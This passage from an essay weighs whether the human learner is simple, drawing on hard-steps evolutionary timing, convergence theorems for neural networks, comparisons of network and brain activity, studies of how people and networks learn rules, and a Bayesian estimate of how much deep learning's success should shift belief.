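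Other lineages provide better evidence than our own, because we could have existed to observe them even if they had not become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and elephants, whose lineage separated about 100 million years ago, rival apes in some tests. So evolving a fairly flexible learner from a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck.

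This evidence has three limits. First, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps also some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Associative learning may have evolved only once, and so may the structure behind the mushroom body and the cortex. Second, an octopus may learn in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program cannot become a general thinker. Third, similar behaviour does not show that the underlying learning algorithms are similar, let alone short.

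No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so for the last stage Shulman and Bostrom turn to timing. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. If evolution needs n hard steps in sequence and completes them all within T years, the chance that it had already finished by year t is

(t/T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets where it evolves would reach it this early, and if it takes 30, fewer than one in 600 would. The same reasoning implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is consistent with the view that human intelligence came from modest changes to an ape's brain, but those changes could have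 been either improvements to a general learner or additions to a large set of modules.

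## What likeness between artificial and human learners can show

A transformer can learn English grammar from text. Someone might conclude from this that a simple, general learner can acquire grammar, that a child could acquire it in the same way, or that children actually do. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before it and needs further assumptions.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
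| A simple general learner can acquire the ability | The learner succeeds on new cases, and nobody built the ability into it |
| Humans could acquire it that way | The learner also works with a child's experience, time and neurons, and a genome can specify it |
| Humans do acquire it that way | The brain works like this learner and not like some other system that would do equally well |

Large language models have settled the weakest conclusion for most of English grammar. The experiments with chicks, head cameras and the BabyLM models tested whether humans could learn that way. The argument from simplicity requires the strongest conclusion, and also that the brain's version of the learner has a short specification.

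### What a model can contribute to the debate about innate knowledge

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use terms from the philosophy of science to make a similar distinction between how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, and how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that produces it. Their example of a how-possibly explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid becomes segregated even though a counter can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it does not explain how any real city became segregated.

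Language models can provide counterexamples in the debate about innate knowledge, because nativists often claim that learning something without innate constraints is impossible, as Chomsky did about grammar. A model that learns grammar without innate constraints on language would refute that claim. This would remove one argument for the view that children are born with grammatical knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the view is false.

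Suzuki and Sugawara add that the counterexample has to be credible given what else researchers know. A model that needed far more words than any child hears is a poor counterexample to a claim about children. They also argue that critics who dismiss language models because they do not work like brains overlook their value as counterexamples, and that Piantadosi and others treat a possible route to grammar as if it were the one children take.

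### From a good match to a mechanism

Many researchers try to reach the strongest conclusion, that a network works as people do, usually by showing that its behaviour or internal activity correlates with theirs. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this reasoning often contains a logical fallacy. If a network works as people do, its activity should correlate with theirs, but other kinds of network could produce the same correlation. Similarly, a clockwork clock and a digital clock can look identical from the front and always show the same time, but opening one would not show how the other works.

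Guest and Martin also point out that researchers treat successes and failures differently. A network can label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. If a good match proved that a network works like a person, this failure would prove that it does not. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs adjustment.

The logical point is correct, but little scientific evidence amounts to deductive proof. A correlation can still make a hypothesis more probable, by an amount that depends on how likely the correlation would have been if the network and the brain worked differently. Guest and Martin accept arguments from analogy when facts about the subject support them, and they borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. Measuring the melting point of one sample of a chemical element establishes it for every sample, but measuring one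 piece of wax reveals little about the next, because waxes are mixtures of different substances. If there are very few ways to build a powerful learner, learners are like samples of an element, and studying an artificial one reveals a good deal about the brain.

### Pope's claim that few learning processes work

Pope thinks very few learning methods work well, which would explain why brains and leading AI systems learn in similar ways. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he lists alternatives that researchers have tried, including networks that edit their own weights, networks trained to act as learning rules for other networks, more elaborate versions of gradient descent, and rules modelled on biological neurons. He writes that these mostly do not work very well. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million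 weights by adjusting only 40 quantities, and another that joined parts of separately trained networks.

The last two results suggest that one training procedure, applied to similar data, tends to produce similar networks, but they do not show how many other procedures would have worked.

The list of failures is better evidence, but it has two weaknesses. It dates from 2023, before DiscoRL showed that a trained network can work very well as a learning rule. It also includes rules modelled on biological neurons. The brain learns using biological neurons, so if researchers' best guesses at their rules train networks badly, the brain probably uses a rule that nobody has yet identified. The similarity Pope describes is therefore in the general plan, which is to learn mainly by prediction and partly from reward. Many learning rules could fit that plan, some of them much longer than others.

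### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins gave a more general reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. A huge variety of networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. They call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second, so moving to a harder task can never add solutions.

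A strict requirement could still leave very different solutions. A clock that must stay accurate to within a second a year cannot be clockwork, but it could be an atomic clock or a cheap quartz clock that corrects itself by radio.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the remaining solutions must be alike. It compares two networks of the same layered type that solve the same task. Two layers match weakly if a linear formula, which can only stretch, rotate and shift, converts one layer's activity into the other's. They match strongly if their individual units correspond, apart from differences of scale.

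1. The unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises in proportion. A graph of its output therefore has a bend at the threshold.
2. If the next layer uses this unit, the bend also appears in the next layer's activity.
3. A linear formula cannot add or remove a bend. So if the two networks match weakly at both layers, the second network must have a bend for the same inputs.
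4. The second network therefore has a unit with the same threshold.

Let d be the number of units in a layer and m the fewest that a network of this type can use to do the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the units must match strongly. If a task requires 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90 per cent of them match strongly. A further theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and match weakly at the last layer, they also match strongly at the earlier ones, except in special cases that have zero probability when weights are chosen at random.

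Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains probably have to converge if both are minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They cite some experimental support for the effect of difficulty from Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike, even though their weights became more different. But nobody has shown that brains are minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi only speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains to save energy. Training also does not choose weights at random, so it could in principle lead networks into the special cases.

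The larger difficulty for the argument from simplicity is that these theorems describe only finished networks, not how they formed. They apply equally to a network trained by gradient descent, one trained by some unknown rule of the brain, and one whose connections are all innate. If a task largely determines what a successful network looks like, the finished network reveals very little about the process that produced it. Strong convergence would therefore make it harder to infer the brain's learning rule from its adult activity.

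Pope needs a similar principle for learners. He could argue that learning many different things from limited experience is a very hard task that few procedures can manage. This is plausible, but no theorem proves it. Jordan and colleagues searched for synaptic rules and found two quite different ones that detected a repeated pattern about equally well. That task was easy, though, and one of the rules might have failed at a harder one.

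### Other reasons for the resemblance

Even a close resemblance is weak evidence of convergence if it has another explanation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they will reproduce human opinions, mistakes and phrasing whether or not they learn as people do. Pope grants that human text makes these models more like humans than their learning processes alone would. A resemblance is stronger evidence when the network's data did not come from people, or when the shared trait is not in the data, such as how long it takes to learn a new rule.

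The designs are not fully independent of the brain either. Suzuki and Sugawara note that the convolutional networks that best established the comparison with vision have layers meant to mirror the stages of the visual system. Cao and Yamins reply that the networks that best predicted brain activity came from engineers who knew little neuroscience and wanted to win image-recognition contests. They admit, though, that those engineers were using ideas that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier. The design of transformers draws less on the brain, so their successes are better evidence that engineers reached similar solutions independently.

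Another problem is that researchers seldom publish failed designs. If a laboratory tries 20 networks, and each has a one in ten chance of resembling the brain by luck, at least one will match by luck 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A reader who sees only the successes learns almost nothing from them. If the laboratory had tried only one network, luck would be a much worse explanation for a match, because it would produce one only 10 per cent of the time.

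The history of AI has a similar bias in favour of simple learners. A small team can write a short learning procedure in a few months. A mind made of ten thousand specialised mechanisms might work just as well, but no team has the resources to design, build and adjust them all. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and can produce mechanisms that nobody understands. Every successful general AI system so far has a fairly simple training procedure, partly because of the limits on what engineers can build.

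### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers usually compare networks with brains by showing both the same pictures. For each recorded part of the brain, they fit a weighted sum of the network's units to its responses, then test the sum on new pictures. In vision, the order of a network's layers matches the order of the brain's visual areas, although nobody trained the networks to do this. As Suzuki and Sugawara describe, early layers best predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, middle layers an intermediate area, and late layers the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

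Very different networks predict the brain's responses about equally well. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human brain scans. When other factors were equal, transformers predicted the brain's responses nearly as well as convolutional networks, and models that learned from images alone did nearly as well as models that learned to match images with text. Because such different designs score nearly the same, the test cannot identify which of them the brain is most like, let alone which learning rule the brain uses.

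In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of activity, in networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these made little difference to its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence for convergence, because the same features are evidently useful to many kinds of system. But the features that the networks share with the brain are the ones that do not depend on how the networks are built or trained.

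Other results show that a match between a model and a brain can reveal little about where the brain's abilities came from. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models can predict how the visual system responds to images in both monkeys and humans. Monkeys do not learn human language, so the match cannot mean that language shaped their vision. Suzuki and Sugawara report that transformers can partly predict the brain's responses to sentences even before any training. They also cite a reanalysis of the same brain scans in which simple quantities, such as sentence length and word position, explained much of the trained models' success.

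A good overall score can also hide differences between networks and brains. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* describes a test of whether 14 convolutional networks represent an object the same way when its appearance changes, for example when it moves or grows. This constancy increases from lower to higher visual areas in the human brain, but it decreased from lower to higher layers in the networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise argues that patterns of similarity across several brain regions show the limits of such models.

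Research on grid cells is a warning that modellers' choices can help produce a likeness between networks and brains. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced places, which form a triangular grid across the floor. Several groups trained networks to keep track of their own position and found units that behaved like grid cells, which suggested that the task alone was enough to produce them. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They found that networks could learn the task without developing grid cells, and that modellers' choices, such as the form in which the network had to report its position, largely determined whether the cells appeared. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the networks resembled brains partly because the researchers already knew what they hoped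 to find. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, cites several later papers on the dispute.

*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* uses such a model more cautiously. It describes a network that learned to tell individual images apart without category labels. The network still came to represent members of a category in similar ways, and its representations partly matched the brain's. The paper argues that some category structure can therefore be learned without any specific pressure to form categories. That argument supports the weakest of the three conclusions and does not depend on how well the network matches the brain.

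### People and networks learning the same rules

A trained network reveals little about how it learned, so comparing people and networks while they are learning is more informative. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bee, one for each combination of two wing lengths, two body patterns and two numbers of legs. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", was right more often than chance but failed for some bees. Each person saw every kind of bee 48 times and was told after each choice whether it was correct. The researchers also trained small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, on the same problems.

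Rubruck and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the number of features that would change the answer if they changed alone. For a rule based on wing length, sensitivity is 1 for every bee. For the rule "a bee is good if it has an odd number of these features: short wings, stripes and six legs", it is 3, because changing any of them changes the answer. They estimated from each person's choices which rule that person was following at each point, and found that the sensitivity of these rules rose during learning. It rose in the networks too, and both people and networks were quicker to learn the bees that fitted the one-feature rules.

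The order of learning is harder to explain by shared data or a flexible fitting method, but many learners would show it. A person might consciously test one feature at a time before looking for exceptions, while a network adjusts all its weights a little after each example. Both will find a single helpful feature first because it gives a consistent signal from the beginning. The result makes it more plausible that people and networks have similar biases, but it doesn't indicate that they have similar learning rules.

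Rubruck and colleagues also hid one feature of each bee and asked people to guess. Among the 20 people they could analyse, those who had relied on a feature during learning tended to rely on it again. An early preference for simple rules may therefore affect how people later generalise, though the sample was small.

### How strongly people prefer simple explanations

Another experiment compared people's preference for simplicity with a mathematical standard. About 200 people saw ten dots and two shapes, and decided which shape contained the point the dots were scattered around. Suppose one shape is a single point, the other is a line, and the dots lie equally far from both. If the line has ten equally likely positions and only one is near the dots, then dots are about a tenth as likely to appear in this area under the line as under the point. An ideal observer therefore chooses the point.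 The line is the more complex explanation because it could have accounted for dots in many other places.

The researchers varied four aspects of complexity and measured how much each affected people's choices. On their scale, an observer who ignores complexity and chooses the nearest shape scores 0, and an ideal observer scores 1. They then told a second group of about 200 people to choose the nearest shape, so the best score for that group was 0.

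| Aspect of complexity | Asked which shape produced the dots | Asked which shape was nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions (a line against a point) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Whether the best fit is at the end of a shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| How the shape curves near the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Overall size of the shape | 0.23 | 0.19 |

People, unlike artificial networks, preferred simpler shapes even when this made their answers worse. Networks trained to find the source of the dots developed a nearly ideal preference for simplicity, while those trained to choose the nearest shape had almost none. So at least in this task, the preference was more persistent in people than in networks.

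The experiment also illustrates why a preference for simple hypotheses does not show that the learner is simple. Choosing the nearest shape is the simpler procedure, but it involves no preference for simplicity. An ideal observer needs a more complex procedure, because it has to average over every position within each shape. The networks that came closest to this ideal each contained two copies of a large image-recognition network and several additional parts. People may also have learned their preference for simplicity, since adults have decades of experience in which simpler explanations often turned out to be right.

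### Endress's objection

The psychologist Ansgar Endress doubts that people have a general preference for simplicity. Endress argues in *In defense of epicycles* (2023) that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to how easily people learn something. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more readily than they notice that it contains the same shape twice. Yet to draw the symmetrical figure, one has to reverse the shape as well as copy and move it.

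His strongest examples involve a single rule that is easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Seven-month-old babies who hear made-up words such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" notice that the last two syllables are the same, and recognise the pattern in new words such as "bapopo". Adults can learn such repetition patterns in vowels but have great difficulty learning them in consonants, and infants show a similar difference. Rats learn the vowel and consonant patterns equally well. Adults also failed to learn the pattern "noun, noun, verb", but could learn the same pattern when animals and clothes replaced nouns and verbs. The formal rule is identical in each comparison, so its complexity cannot explain the difference.

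One reply is that simplicity depends on a reference language, and that the brain's language may describe a repeated vowel more briefly than a repeated consonant. Endress would agree that any useful measure must start from the operations real learners have. But if researchers infer the brain's language from what people find easy, the claim that people prefer what is simple in that language explains nothing. They need to identify the language from other evidence, such as how neurons respond, and then use it to predict what people will learn easily.

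His examples also bear on how general the human learner is. If innate limits alone made the same rule harder in some domains than in others, the brain's learning procedure would need different settings for different domains, which would make its specification longer. But some of the differences may come from experience. In many languages, consonants do more than vowels to distinguish words, so learners may come to treat them differently.

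### How far deep learning's success should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule offers a way to estimate how much all this matters. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the human learner is simple or complex. If it is simple, they would have given deep learning an 80 per cent chance of succeeding as it has, since a simple learner of the right kind must exist for engineers to find. If it is complex, they would have given it 50 per cent, because engineers might still find a different, simpler route to similar abilities. Then

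P(simple | success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Deep learning's success has raised the probability only from 50 to 62 per cent. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 20 per cent to 29 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about the figure of 50 per cent, the chance that deep learning would have succeeded if human minds depended on something very different. Pope thinks that few learning processes work, so he might put it at only 10 per cent, which would raise the answer to 89 per cent. Someone who thinks that minds, like clocks, can work in many ways might put it at 80 per cent, in which case the success of deep learning is no evidence either way.

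Further successes of the same kind add little evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the first would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 91 per cent, but transformers' successes with text, images and sound are not independent. Once a transformer had learned language, it was likely to do well with sound however the brain works. If the chance of that second success were 95 per cent under one hypothesis about the brain and 90 per cent under the other, it would raise a probability of 62 per cent only to 63 per cent.

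Stronger evidence has to be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The table gives examples, each starting from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if the human learner is simple | Probability if it is complex | Resulting chance that it is simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning succeeds | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62 per cent |
| Neuroscientists find one learning rule throughout the cortex | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75 per cent |
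| A simple network with a child's experience learns language at a child's pace and makes the same mistakes in the same order | 0.40 | 0.08 | 83 per cent |
| Newborns' brains contain detailed circuits for many separate mental abilities | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14 per cent |

A simple network that learned like a child would be the strongest evidence that human learners are simple, because a complex learner would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, in the same order, as a network that lacked its innate mechanisms. Such a match is not very likely even if human learners are simple, since researchers could easily choose the wrong simple network. Failure to find a match would therefore not count heavily against a simple human learner. Finding one learning rule throughout the cortex would be weaker evidence, because a brain like that could still have a great many innate circuits outside the cortex.
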